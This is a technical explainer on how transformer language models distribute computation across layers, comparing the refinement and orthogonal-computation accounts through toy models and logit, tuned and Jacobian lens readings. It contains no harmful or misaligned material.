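# How Transformer Language Models Spread Computation Across Layers: Refining an Output Direction or Computing in Orthogonal Directions

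## The two accounts and the results each one predicts

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model computes this prediction through a stack of layers, with 12 in a small research model and 96 in GPT-3. Each layer adds a vector to a running total, and the final total determines the prediction.

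Researchers have two accounts of what these additions do. In the refinement account, the total points roughly toward the answer well before the end, and successive layers strengthen and correct it. In the orthogonal-computation account, most layers work in directions that don't change the answer's score, and the last few layers add the answer's direction. The difference matters to people who inspect intermediate layers to predict a model's output. If the orthogonal-computation account is right, a reading along the answer's direction shows nothing until late, no matter how much of the computation is already done.

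### From tokens to scores

The computation starts with a lookup. An embedding matrix holds one vector for each token, 1,600 numbers long in the largest version of GPT-2. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running total kept at each token position. Every layer then adds to it twice. First comes an attention block, which takes a weighted average of information from the current and earlier positions. Attention is the only route by which one position affects another. Then comes a feed-forward block (also "MLP"), which applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. With the layers numbered from 1, the equations that Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give for the now-standard design come to this:

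a_l = Attention(Norm(h_(l−1)))

m_l = FeedForward(Norm(h_(l−1) + a_l))

h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

Here h_l is the residual stream after layer l, and Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before a block processes it. The layer's update is u_l = a_l + m_l, so h_l = h_(l−1) + u_l. After all L layers, the final state is the embedding plus every update, h_L = h_0 + u_1 + … + u_L. Because layers only add to the stream and never overwrite it, a layer can remove earlier content only by adding the negative of that content.

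After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token (50,257 rows in GPT-2). The score, or logit, of token t is the dot product of its row w_t with the normalized vector, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The logit depends only on the normalized vector's component along w_t, so the direction of w_t is the token's output direction. When a test compares two candidate answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", the output direction to use is the difference w_Paris − w_Rome, because the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities equals the dot product of that difference with the normalized vector.

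Normalization usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, so a tester has to fold those gains into the unembedding rows before measuring angles in the stream. It also divides by the size of the whole vector, so a component orthogonal to every row still shrinks all the logits by the same factor and makes the model less confident.

The stream at each position begins as the embedding of the current token but must end as a prediction of the next one. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) decoded every layer of Gemma-2-2B on a sample passage as though it were the last. The result was mostly the current token up to layer 6, and the next token or something close to it from layer 21. In between, much of the output matched neither. The two accounts differ on what happens in these middle layers.

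### The refinement account

The idea that layers refine an estimate comes from image recognition. Deleting any one layer from VGG, an older network without additive connections, raises its error rate on a ten-class task to about 90 percent, which is chance. Deleting a layer from a residual network, the kind of image classifier that made additive layers popular in 2015, reduces performance only a little. Residual networks therefore fit badly with the textbook view that each layer builds a new and more abstract representation from the one below. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, concluded that successive layers keep re-estimating the same features. If A is the value a feature is converging to and a_k is its value after layer k, their account predicts that a_k − A averages zero over many inputs and that later layers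 only reduce its spread. In a 50-layer network tested on 5,000 images, the average difference stayed near zero in three of the network's four stages, and the spread shrank from block to block.

Note that this is a claim about features, and says nothing about the output. A layer that sharpens an estimate of where the edges are refines in Greff's sense without moving the answer at all. The link to the output came from Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*. Write the loss, the number that measures how bad a prediction is, as a function of the residual vector, and expand it to first order:

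loss(h_L) ≈ loss(h_i) + the sum over later layers of (update · gradient of the loss)

Training lowers the left side, so it favours updates whose dot product with the gradient is negative. Each layer should therefore take a small step that reduces the loss. On image classifiers, the cosine between update and gradient was negative at every block, most strongly in the late ones. But in some networks the early blocks changed the vector by up to twice its length, and removing them severely damaged performance. The paper attributes representation learning to those blocks and refinement only to the later ones, so the refinement account applied to only part of the network from the start.

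For language models, the blogger nostalgebraist stated the refinement account in *interpreting GPT* (2020), after applying GPT-2's final readout to its intermediate layers, a method now called the logit lens. A decent guess at the next token appeared around the middle of the network, and later layers seemed to refine it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, repeated the downhill test on Pythia 6.9B, an open language model. At every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95 percent of the time. Its size never exceeded 0.05, but this was still far more than chance, since only 5 percent of random vector pairs in a space that large had a cosine of −0.0006 or lower. Supporters of either account can cite this result, because the updates consistently pointed downhill, yet at most 0.25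 percent (0.05 squared) of an update's squared length lay along the gradient and the rest was orthogonal to it.

The most recent version is the "Guess-then-Refine" framework that Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) propose in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. They found that the top-ranked tokens in early layers are mostly frequent ones, which serve as statistical guesses until later layers use context to revise them. "Refine" is a very loose term for this, because later layers that change "the" to "Paris" have replaced the guess.

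### The orthogonal-computation account

The other account grew out of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer reads part of it through one linear projection and adds its result back through another. The stream has hundreds or even tens of thousands of dimensions, while a single attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) often works with 64 or 128, so two heads can write to separate subspaces and never interact. Information that one layer stores in a subspace stays there until another layer deletes it. The paper also reports that in wide models the embedding and unembedding vectors, through which tokens enter and leave the stream, are concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves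 most of the space free for intermediate results.

That shows only that there is room for computation away from the output. Elhage and colleagues also expected the space to be crowded. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written into the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one, so their intermediate results must overlap.

Oskin (2026) made the strong claim in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, which argued from trained 12-layer models that they work in two phases. In the first, every block writes nearly at right angles to the output direction. In the second, the late feed-forward blocks add the answer along that direction as new content. Oskin suggested that this arrangement helps because attention averages vectors from many positions, and if those vectors carried next-token predictions, averaging would mix predictions from different positions.

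The two accounts are compatible in their loose forms, because one vector can hold a developing prediction in some directions and intermediate computation in others. The survey post *Gears-Level Mental Models of Transformer Interpretability* (2022) says that they do not exclude each other, and *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026), a study of transformers for tabular data, calls two closely related views "non-competing". The survey post also distinguishes a strong version of refinement, in which the middle states *are* early predictions, from a weak version, in which they only *contain* early predictions. The weak version is compatible with nearly anything. The accounts can still disagree about how much of the layers' work falls along the output direction and at what depth the answer appears there.

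### Four meanings of "orthogonal"

Two vectors are orthogonal when their dot product is zero. The word always needs a second vector, and the literature supplies four different ones. An update u_l can be orthogonal to

- the output direction w, so that u_l · w = 0 and the layer leaves the answer's score alone, normalization aside;
- the incoming residual vector, so that u_l · h_(l−1) = 0 and the layer neither strengthens nor erases the total as it stands;
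- the other layers' updates, so that u_l · u_k = 0 for every other layer k;
- every row of the unembedding, so that the layer moves no token's score at all.

The orthogonal-computation account is only the claim about the output direction. The claim about every row implies it, because the output direction is itself a row or a difference of two rows. The reverse is not true, because an update along the row for "Rome" can leave the score for "Paris" unchanged and still be visible to anyone decoding the layer. With 50,257 rows in a space of 768 dimensions, as in Oskin's models, there may be no direction exactly orthogonal to every row, so the claim about every row may hold only approximately. An update orthogonal to all earlier updates is also orthogonal to the incoming vector if it is orthogonal to the embedding too, because the incoming vector is the sum of the embedding and those updates.

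Beyond that the claims come apart, and three perpendicular axes are enough to show it. Let e1 be the output direction.

- The stream holds e2 and a layer adds e1. The update is orthogonal to the incoming vector and to the earlier update, and it lies entirely on the output direction.
- The stream holds e2 and a layer adds more e2. Now the update is orthogonal to the output direction and parallel to everything before it. If no row has a component on e2, it is orthogonal to the whole unembedding as well.
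- Two layers have written e2 and e3, and the next adds e2 − e3. This update is orthogonal to the incoming sum and to neither of its parts.

People confuse an update's angle to the incoming vector with its angle to the output direction. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, studied eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found updates approximately orthogonal to the incoming vector at all depths. In roughly the last fifth of the layers, these updates also align the vector with the winning token's unembedding direction, so their orthogonality alone does not support the orthogonal-computation account. Csordás and colleagues interpret a positive cosine between update and incoming vector as strengthening an existing feature, a negative one as erasing, and zero as writing something new. In Llama 3.1 70B, they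 found mostly erasing in the later part of the first half of the layers and strengthening after the midpoint. This strengthening refines the answer only if the incoming vector already points at the answer, which the cosine does not measure.

High similarity between the whole states after neighbouring layers is also no evidence for refinement. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, considered an idealized network whose updates are uncorrelated across layers and equal in spread. Under these assumptions, the similarity of the states after layers k and l (for k smaller than l, on a standard scale from 0 to 1) is k/l. After layers 31 and 32 it is 0.97, even though the updates are uncorrelated, because 31 of the 32 updates that add up to the later state are also in the earlier one. In fifteen of sixteen real models, the states were more alike than uncorrelated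 updates would make them, and controls traced most of the excess to correlations between updates. The similarity measure ignores rotations, so it can't show whether the updates correlate along the output direction.

Random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are usually nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two of them typically has a magnitude of about 0.04 in 768 dimensions and about 0.01 in 8,192. Because an angle close to 90 degrees is expected by chance, a measured angle should be compared with a suitable random baseline.

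### Three toy models with the same answer

A small example shows which tests can distinguish the two accounts. Suppose the text contains two facts, a and b, each equal to +1 or −1, and the correct answer is their product ab. The stream has four perpendicular axes, e1 to e4. The output direction is e1, so the coordinate on e1 is the score, and its sign is the model's answer. The stream starts at zero, there is no normalization, and attention can fetch a and b from earlier positions at any layer.

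Model R refines. Every layer works out ab and adds it along e1.

Model D, the drifting model, accumulates the same total, but each layer erases the total from its old axis, adds ab, and writes the result on a new axis. Only layer 4 writes it on e1. *interpreting GPT* describes an earlier version of this model, a network that rotates its vector at each layer. That network would compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, but applying the final readout to its middle layers would produce nonsense. nostalgebraist thought there was little reason for real models to do this, since additive layers make it easy to leave the vector in place. Belrose and colleagues call the milder version found in real models representational drift.

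Model O computes in orthogonal directions. Layer 1 stores a on e2, layer 2 stores b on e3, and layer 3 does nothing. Layer 4 multiplies the coordinates on e2 and e3 and writes four times their product on e1.

| State after | Model R | Model D | Model O |
|---|---|---|---|
| layer 1 | ab on e1 | ab on e2 | a on e2 |
| layer 2 | 2ab on e1 | 2ab on e3 | a on e2, b on e3 |
| layer 3 | 3ab on e1 | 3ab on e4 | a on e2, b on e3 |
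| layer 4 | 4ab on e1 | 4ab on e1 | a on e2, b on e3, 4ab on e1 |

All three toy models give the right answer with the same score on every input. Model R is more realistic than it looks, at least for images, because *Residual Alignment* (2024) shows that the successive states of a trained residual network are equally spaced along a nearly straight line. The next table shows the results of three kinds of test on the toy models. The numbers are for a = b = 1, but the trained lens is fitted on all four input pairs, equally often.

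| Test | Model R | Model D | Model O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens after layers 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 4 |
| Layers where a trained linear lens recovers ab | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 4 only |
| Final score, e1 removed after layer 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Final score, e2 removed after layer 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Final score, e4 removed after layer 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The logit lens, which here reads the coordinate on e1, separates refinement from the other two but gives identical traces for drift and orthogonal computation. So the blank middle layers that Lys and colleagues found in Gemma fit Model D and Model O equally well. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, points out that existing methods generally do not distinguish a mere change of coordinates between layers from a functionally meaningful update. Yoo fits each layer transition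 with simple maps that treat every token separately, and looks for the important computation in what those maps miss. Model O is a counterexample to using this remainder as a test of computation. Its multiplication happens within a single position, and a linear map fitted only to near neighbours of one input reproduces it perfectly, so the one real computation in the network would leave no remainder.

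A lens trained for each layer does separate drift from orthogonal computation. In Model D, the answer always lies along some axis, which a linear map can find. In Model O, no linear map succeeds before layer 4, because ab is uncorrelated with both a and b over the four input pairs, so the best linear guess is zero. This failure depends on balanced inputs, which real text doesn't provide. If b were +1 nine times in ten, ab would equal a nine times in ten, and a trained lens could predict the answer that often at layer 1, before any layer had multiplied a and b.

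Removing a direction and then running the remaining layers gives a third pattern of results. Removing e1 after layer 3 erases the three units Model R has accumulated, but layer 4 still adds its one. The same removal has no effect on Model D or Model O. Distinguishing those two requires removing e2 or e4, and in a real model the tester isn't told which axes to try. The size of the drop also helps. Removing the axis that holds Model D's running total leaves a quarter of its score, while removing one factor of Model O's product reduces its score to zero.

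Some popular evidence for refinement is consistent with both accounts. *Gears-Level Mental Models* reports that in a principal component analysis of all the states GPT-2 passes through for one prediction, a single direction explains about 88 percent of the variance, and that this direction decodes to the final answer about 77 percent of the time. In the same analysis of Model O's four states, one direction explains about 95 percent of the variance and is five degrees away from e1, even though nothing lies on e1 until the last layer. The last write dominates the variance because it is the largest.

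The downhill test has a similar weakness because its outcome depends on which gradient the tester computes. If the gradient is computed back through the remaining layers, Models D and O both pass. O's first write, a on e2, lowers the eventual loss because layer 4 will multiply it by b. The formula in Jastrzębski's derivation instead describes a gradient computed by applying the final readout directly to the intermediate vector. That gradient lies along e1, so the test detects no progress in either model until layer 4. Only this second version tests whether layers write along the output direction.

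The cosine that Csordás and colleagues use distinguishes these models at layer 4, where it is 1 for Model R, −0.6 for Model D (which has to erase the old copy) and 0 for Model O. But a drifting model could leave its old copies in place, and its cosine would then be 0, the same as Model O's.

Real models may also fall between Models D and O. If layer 3 of Model O did the multiplication and stored the product on e4, and layer 4 only copied it to e1, the work would still happen in directions orthogonal to the output and the answer would still arrive there late, but a trained lens would recover it one layer before the logit lens. A gap between the two lenses therefore shows that the answer can be predicted from somewhere off the output direction, but not whether it drifted there or a layer computed it there. The gap is large in Lombardo and colleagues' two 32-billion-parameter models, where trained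 lenses ranked the final token first at about 20 percent of positions from layer 1 on, while the logit lens recovered almost nothing until the last phase. That rules out a pure Model R for those networks. It is weaker evidence that the answer already exists at layer 1, because some next tokens follow from the current token alone. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack", a pairing that a lens can learn from the embedding before the model has done any work on the context.

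## Reading intermediate layers with the logit lens

The logit lens reads a next-token prediction from an unfinished state. It applies the model's final normalization and unembedding to the residual stream after an intermediate layer l, as though l were the last layer:

p_l = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_l))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, and p_l gives every token a probability. The final state is h_l plus all the later updates, so Belrose and colleagues describe the lens as setting those updates to zero. The lens adds no trained parameters, so a correct reading can't be a result of training the lens.

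### Taking the reading

The tester first picks the positions to decode, usually just the last token of the prompt if the question has one right answer. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) generated short family stories ending in a phrase like "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", so that the model has to give its whole answer ("daughter") in the next token. For a claim about a model in general, the tester should average over many positions in ordinary text.

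At each layer, the tester normalizes the hidden state once, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix and applies the softmax. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why instructions to avoid a word backfire, checks on every prompt that the last layer's reading matches the model's output, which catches a missing or doubled normalization. When a target word spans several tokens, the study measures only the first token.

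Four numbers are worth recording, and they answer different questions.

- **Rank of the final token.** How many tokens still score higher than the one the model will predict? Rank depends only on order, so it ignores anything that scales all the logits together. It also ignores how close the race is.
- **Probability of the final token.** How strongly would the model favour this token if it stopped here? This depends on every other token's logit as well.
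- **Divergence from the final distribution.** How much of the whole prediction still has to change? The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over tokens t of p_L(t) · log₂(p_L(t)/p_l(t)), which is zero at the last layer.
- **Settling layer.** From which layer on does the final token stay on top? A token that leads at layer 3, loses the lead and regains it at layer 30 settles at layer 30. The condition matters because Gupta and colleagues, using a trained lens, found that later layers replace about 60 to 80 percent of early top guesses.

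According to *PatchLens* (2026), the conventional display is a heatmap in which each cell shows the top token and one number, so a published figure often omits the other three numbers.

All four follow the token that the model ends up predicting, which may not be the correct one. On Curth and colleagues' stories with a chain of ten family relations, the correct relation was the top token up to 50 percent of the time at intermediate layers of Phi-4-Reasoning, but only 10 percent of the time at the last layer, where the top token was often a blank. They suspect that the prompt format partly caused this. Tracing only the final token would have missed the correct answer at the intermediate layers.

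### GPT-2 and the case for refinement

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied the lens to a 48-layer GPT-2 as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" before the model converged on "oregressive". After "175", it showed "million", which later layers replaced with a comma, though the correct token was "billion". By the middle layers, the token the model finally predicted usually ranked high, and the divergence between the lens distribution and the model's final distribution then shrank smoothly.

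GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so before any layer has run, the lens returns roughly the current token. After even one layer, the lens almost never returned the input token, and the state was closer to the final output than to the input, as measured by KL divergence. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from input to output, but after seeing these results speculated that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space", immediately turning inputs into guesses and then refining them. This is the strong version of the refinement view, in which the middle states are early predictions.

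The post gave two reasons why training might produce this. Additive layers can easily leave a vector in place, and weight decay favours spreading a change over many layers because it penalizes the sum of squared weights. If ten layers each make a tenth of a change, the penalty is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, compared with 1 for making the whole change in one layer. Both are theoretical arguments that the post did not test on GPT-2.

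Some of the post's other observations fit refinement less well. A state can be close to the output in KL divergence without being far from the input, because KL divergence is not a distance. When nostalgebraist measured divergence from the input, the jump after layer 1 was far smaller, and input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257. In another test, the prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low at that position until the last few layers. The model must have kept the word somewhere to copy it, and the lens showed it well preserved at the position of the first "plasma", so attention may have copied it from there only in the late layers.

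### Feed-forward updates as promoted words

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, decoded the updates instead of the states. A feed-forward block's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

FeedForward(x) = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + …

The weights m_i depend on the input, but the vectors v_i are fixed after training. If we ignore normalization, each term adds m_i (w_t · v_i) to the logit of token t. For each v_i, sorting the whole vocabulary by w_t · v_i therefore gives the same ranking on every input, and an annotator can inspect the top tokens.

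Graduate students looked for a theme among the 30 top tokens of each of ten randomly chosen vectors per layer in a 12-layer GPT-2. One vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". The students could assign 37 percent of the tokens to a theme, compared with 16 percent for randomly generated vectors. Whole feed-forward outputs were harder to interpret, with 11.8 percent of tokens assigned to a theme when themes made up of stopwords and punctuation were excluded.

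The researchers then examined how a token becomes the top prediction in a 24-layer GPT-2. When the final token took the lead for good, the ten largest terms in the update raised its score by 1.3 each on average, and the strongest raised it by 8.5. When a leading token fell back, the average change in its score was close to zero (0.1), so it lost the lead mostly because other tokens' scores rose. These vectors also affect the model's output. Switching on ten vectors that promote words like "safe" and "thank" cut toxic completions from 58.5 to 30.8 percent on a set of prompts meant to provoke them, though it made the model's predictions somewhat worse.

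This is good evidence that feed-forward blocks write along output directions at many depths, as refinement requires, but weaker evidence about how much of their computation lies along those directions. Geva and colleagues picked terms by size and scored them by dot product, which doesn't show what share of an update is orthogonal to the answer. Also, a vector that promotes drinks in general doesn't favor "coffee" over other drinks.

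Later work also found convergence, but in deeper layers. Curth and colleagues read the intermediate layers of GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with up to 14 billion parameters. In all of them, the 14 permitted family words held most of the probability only from about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In the 28-layer model of *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the target's probability stayed near zero through layer 21. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that when a model has to continue a complex repeated pattern, the distribution can stay flat until the last few layers.

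Later work also found that the last layers can make the prediction less certain. In almost all of Curth and colleagues' models, the probability of the family words fell at the end and the entropy (the spread of the distribution) rose again. Geva and colleagues had already found strong pushes against the leading token in the last two layers of GPT-2. Curth and colleagues suggest that late layers may calibrate the model's confidence.

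### When the trace passes through another word

In multilingual models, the lens can show a correct answer in the wrong language. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2, whose training text was about 90 percent English. They gave it four words with their translations, for example from French to Chinese, and a fifth word to translate. They chose single-token Chinese words with single-token English equivalents so they could read the probability of each directly.

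In the 80-layer, 70-billion-parameter model, the distribution over tokens was nearly uniform through layer 40, with an entropy of 14 bits out of a possible 15. From layer 41 to 70, the entropy was only 1 to 2 bits, and the English word (such as "flower" for the French "fleur") was more probable than the Chinese one. The Chinese word became more probable in the last ten layers. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English, so whether English leads first depends on the task.

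Wendler and colleagues also measured how close the state was to the output directions. Their measure, "token energy", is based on the squared cosine between the state and each unembedding row, averaged over all rows. It is scaled so that a typical row scores 100 percent. Token energy stayed around 20 percent until layer 70 and then rose to 30 percent. In the middle phase, the lens therefore gave high probability to an English word even though the state lay mostly outside the output directions. They concluded that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words, and doesn't first translate into English.

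A state needs only a small component along a token's unembedding row for the logit lens to give that token a high probability. In this model, a normalized state has length about 90 and an unembedding row has length about 1.5, so a cosine of 0.1 gives a logit of about 14. If the other 32,000 tokens have logits near zero, the token gets about 97 percent of the probability, although only 1 percent of the state's squared length lies along its row.

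The detour also means that the result of a refinement test can depend on which output direction the tester holds fixed. Suppose the row for "flower" is c + e and the row for the Chinese word is c + z, where c, e and z are perpendicular unit vectors and c stands for the shared concept. A middle layer holds c + 0.3e, and late layers add 2z. The score along the Chinese row rises from 1.0 to 3.0, so by this measure the middle layers have already made progress and the late layers strengthen it. The score along the Chinese row minus the English row rises from −0.3 to 1.7, so by this measure the middle layers point the wrong way and the late layers write the answer. Both descriptions are correct, so a tester has to choose the direction before looking at the trace and report the choice. The tester should avoid using the row of whichever token leads at each layer, because every state then points at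 its own top token and the test will almost always find refinement.

How much English appears in the middle layers also depends on the model and the measurement. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, found a weaker English signal in Aya-23 than in Llama-2, and a still weaker one in Apertus. Both are more capable multilingual models than Llama-2. On open-ended questions, the logit lens assigned more probability to English than a trained lens or a method that identifies the language whose typical states are closest to a vector. Wendler and colleagues had avoided trained lenses because a lens trained to match the final output would tend to remove any detour through English.

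Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used patching to test the order in which a model settles the language and content of a translation. In a 34-layer Gemma model, they replaced the last position's vector in a failing translation with the vector from a successful one. When the successful translation was into English, a replacement at layer 16 switched the output to English, and a vector from an unrelated sentence worked just as well. It mattered only from layer 17 onward whether the vector came from the right sentence. When the target was another language, the choice of language resolved around layer 24. The signal for English therefore took effect before the content did. A simple account in which the model finds "flower" and then translates it doesn't predict this order. However, the prompts that supplied the English vectors asked for English, so the layer-16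 result alone can't show whether the model defaults to English or the patch carried over the instruction.

### How the reading fails

**Directions change between layers.** The lens assumes that content lies along the same direction at layer 10 as at the end, but *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) says this is often not the case. Belrose and colleagues found that the directions carrying the most variance in Pythia 12B drift steadily with depth. In many models, these directions also change sharply at the last layer. The lens also sets the later updates to zero, so if their average is nonzero, it leaves out a constant offset that the model may rely on.

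**The lens is biased toward some tokens.** Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's distribution over many positions and compared it with the average final distribution. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final outputs of the smallest Pythia model in their comparison differed by 0.0068 bits from those of a Pythia model 75 times its size. A token that the lens is biased toward can therefore look like an early prediction. The control is to repeat the measurement on inputs where the answer should not appear. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), which feeds images into language models, did this with pictures that contained a cat but no dog. On the patches showing the cat, "dog" scored higher than "cat" until about layer 45, so an early "dog" on a picture of a dog would have been weak evidence that the model had recognised it.

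**The logit lens fails on some model families.** In BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that the top token was often the current input token in more than half of the layers. On their sample text, GPT-Neo-2.7B gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. Using one matrix for both embedding and unembedding may contribute, because any remainder of the embedding then decodes as the current token. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) lists both GPT-2 and OPT as models that share this matrix, but GPT-2 rarely shows the problem, so sharing can't be the full explanation.

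**Normalization rescales the components.** The residual vector gets longer with depth, by about 4.5 percent per layer in GPT2-XL according to *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, which compounds to a factor of about eight over 48 layers. Since the lens divides by the current length, a component written by an early layer and left unchanged loses about seven-eighths of its logit by the end. The same division makes small components look large at early layers. Dividing every layer's state by the length of the final state removes this effect.

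Normalization also allows the probability to change without any movement along the output direction. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that write mostly into directions with almost no direct effect on the logits. These neurons change the model's confidence by changing the length of the vector, but they hardly affect the ranking of tokens. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing three such neurons from GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy by over 3 percent but changed the loss by only 0.1 percent. In a version of the model without normalization, removing them changed neither. If a trace shows a jump in probability but not in rank, this effect may be the cause.

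### What a late answer can mean

The answer often appears only in late layers. In the models that Oskin trained, the final token settles at layer 9.2 of 12 on average. A late answer counts against the strong version of refinement for those inputs, but it fits both drift and orthogonal computation, as in Models D and O. The answer may also have been at another position, as with "plasma". Trained lenses recover some of what the logit lens misses. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), they raise mid-layer accuracy from under 0.1 to above 0.3. But as Oskin points out, the state is the same whether the model turned earlier content onto the output direction or added the answer fresh.

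A layer can also hold useful information that the lens doesn't reveal. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) took the average difference between a model's states with and without worked examples of a task, then added this vector to the model's states on new prompts. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, the model then answered correctly more than 10 percent of the time, but the lens did not place the answer among the top ten tokens that often at any layer. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Nadaf accepted a correct answer anywhere in the next few generated tokens, while the lens readings covered only the next one. The readings also came from prompts without the added vector, where the model may have had no answer to decode. But when Nadaf repeated the readings with the vector added, the intermediate layers of Llama and Gemma still showed almost no change on these tasks.

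The logit lens is more informative when the model's final prediction appears early than when it appears late. If the predicted token ranks first from the middle layers on, and doesn't also rank first on control inputs where it would be wrong, then the residual stream already has a component along the output direction in those layers. This rules out both pure drift and pure orthogonal computation for the original inputs.

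## Correcting the reading: tuned and Jacobian lenses

When the logit lens returns nothing useful, the answer may not be in the stream yet, or it may lie along a direction that the unembedding doesn't read. Two newer lenses are meant to distinguish these cases by applying a separate map to each layer's state before the unembedding. The tuned lens learns its map from the model's final outputs. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses a map computed from how small changes at a layer affect the model's outputs. The two can give different readings of the same state because the tuned lens predicts the output, while the J-lens estimates an average causal effect.

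### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues changed the logit lens in two ways. The tuned lens adds a constant vector b_l to stand in for the later updates, which the logit lens sets to zero. It also multiplies the state by a matrix A_l, which can turn the directions in use at layer l into those in use at the end:

q_l = softmax(W_U · Norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

At the start of training, A_l is the identity and b_l is zero, which reproduces the logit lens. Training reduces the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution p_L to q_l, while the model stays fixed. The lens is trained to match the model's output rather than the next word in the text, so it isn't rewarded for learning facts the model lacks.

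Training each lens takes little compute, with 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The lens keeps the model's unembedding, so for the largest GPT-2 it adds a matrix of 2.6 million numbers per layer, while a new unembedding would add 80 million. Training a new unembedding for each layer took longer and often gave worse predictions.

In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens and had much less bias toward particular tokens. It also gave interpretable readings on the GPT-Neo passage where the logit lens failed in the layers before 21. Its predictions generally improved from layer to layer and converged smoothly on the final distribution.

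In Pythia 12B, a lens trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss. The loss was larger between layers whose states varied along less similar directions (rank correlation −0.78). The useful directions in Pythia therefore seem to change gradually, which is evidence against the abrupt drift in Model D. Each layer of Model D erases the old copy of the answer, so a lens trained after layer 1 could not read the answer after layer 2.

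### Frequent words first

Gupta and colleagues based their "Guess-then-Refine" account on published tuned lenses for GPT2-XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded each layer's top guess for the next token. A common word is the best guess without much context, and after the first layer of Pythia, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75 percent of the top guesses, but only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed almost 80 percent of those early guesses, and nearly all first-layer guesses outside the thousand most frequent tokens.

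The final token first reached the top rank at different layers depending on the task. In Pythia and Llama 3, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" reached it around layer 5, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. One-token factual answers reached it around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama 3, but the first token of a longer answer took until about layer 25 in both. For three-token answers in Pythia, the first, second and third tokens reached it around layers 27, 20 and 12. For example, once the model has written "New York", "City" needs much less computation. These figures cover only correct answers. When the models recalled a wrong fact, multi-token answers did not take more layers on average than one-token answers.

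On multiple-choice questions, the first half of the layers moved the valid options to the top of the tuned lens's ranking, and the second half chose among them. Gupta and colleagues checked this without the lens. They took the state from a sentiment question, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model was processing an exam question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter after an early insertion, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a late one. The tuned lens correctly predicted where this switch happened in three of the four models. It failed in Llama 3 because "neutral", which was not an option, ranked near the top. The insertion test shows when the model settles on a set of possible answers, but not when it picks one.

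The common words guessed at early layers may come from the lens rather than the model. A lens that can extract nothing from a state minimizes its training loss by returning the model's average distribution, whose top token is a common word, and the constant b_l alone can produce that distribution. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) reports this effect in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and almost all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b_l, which is the same for every input.

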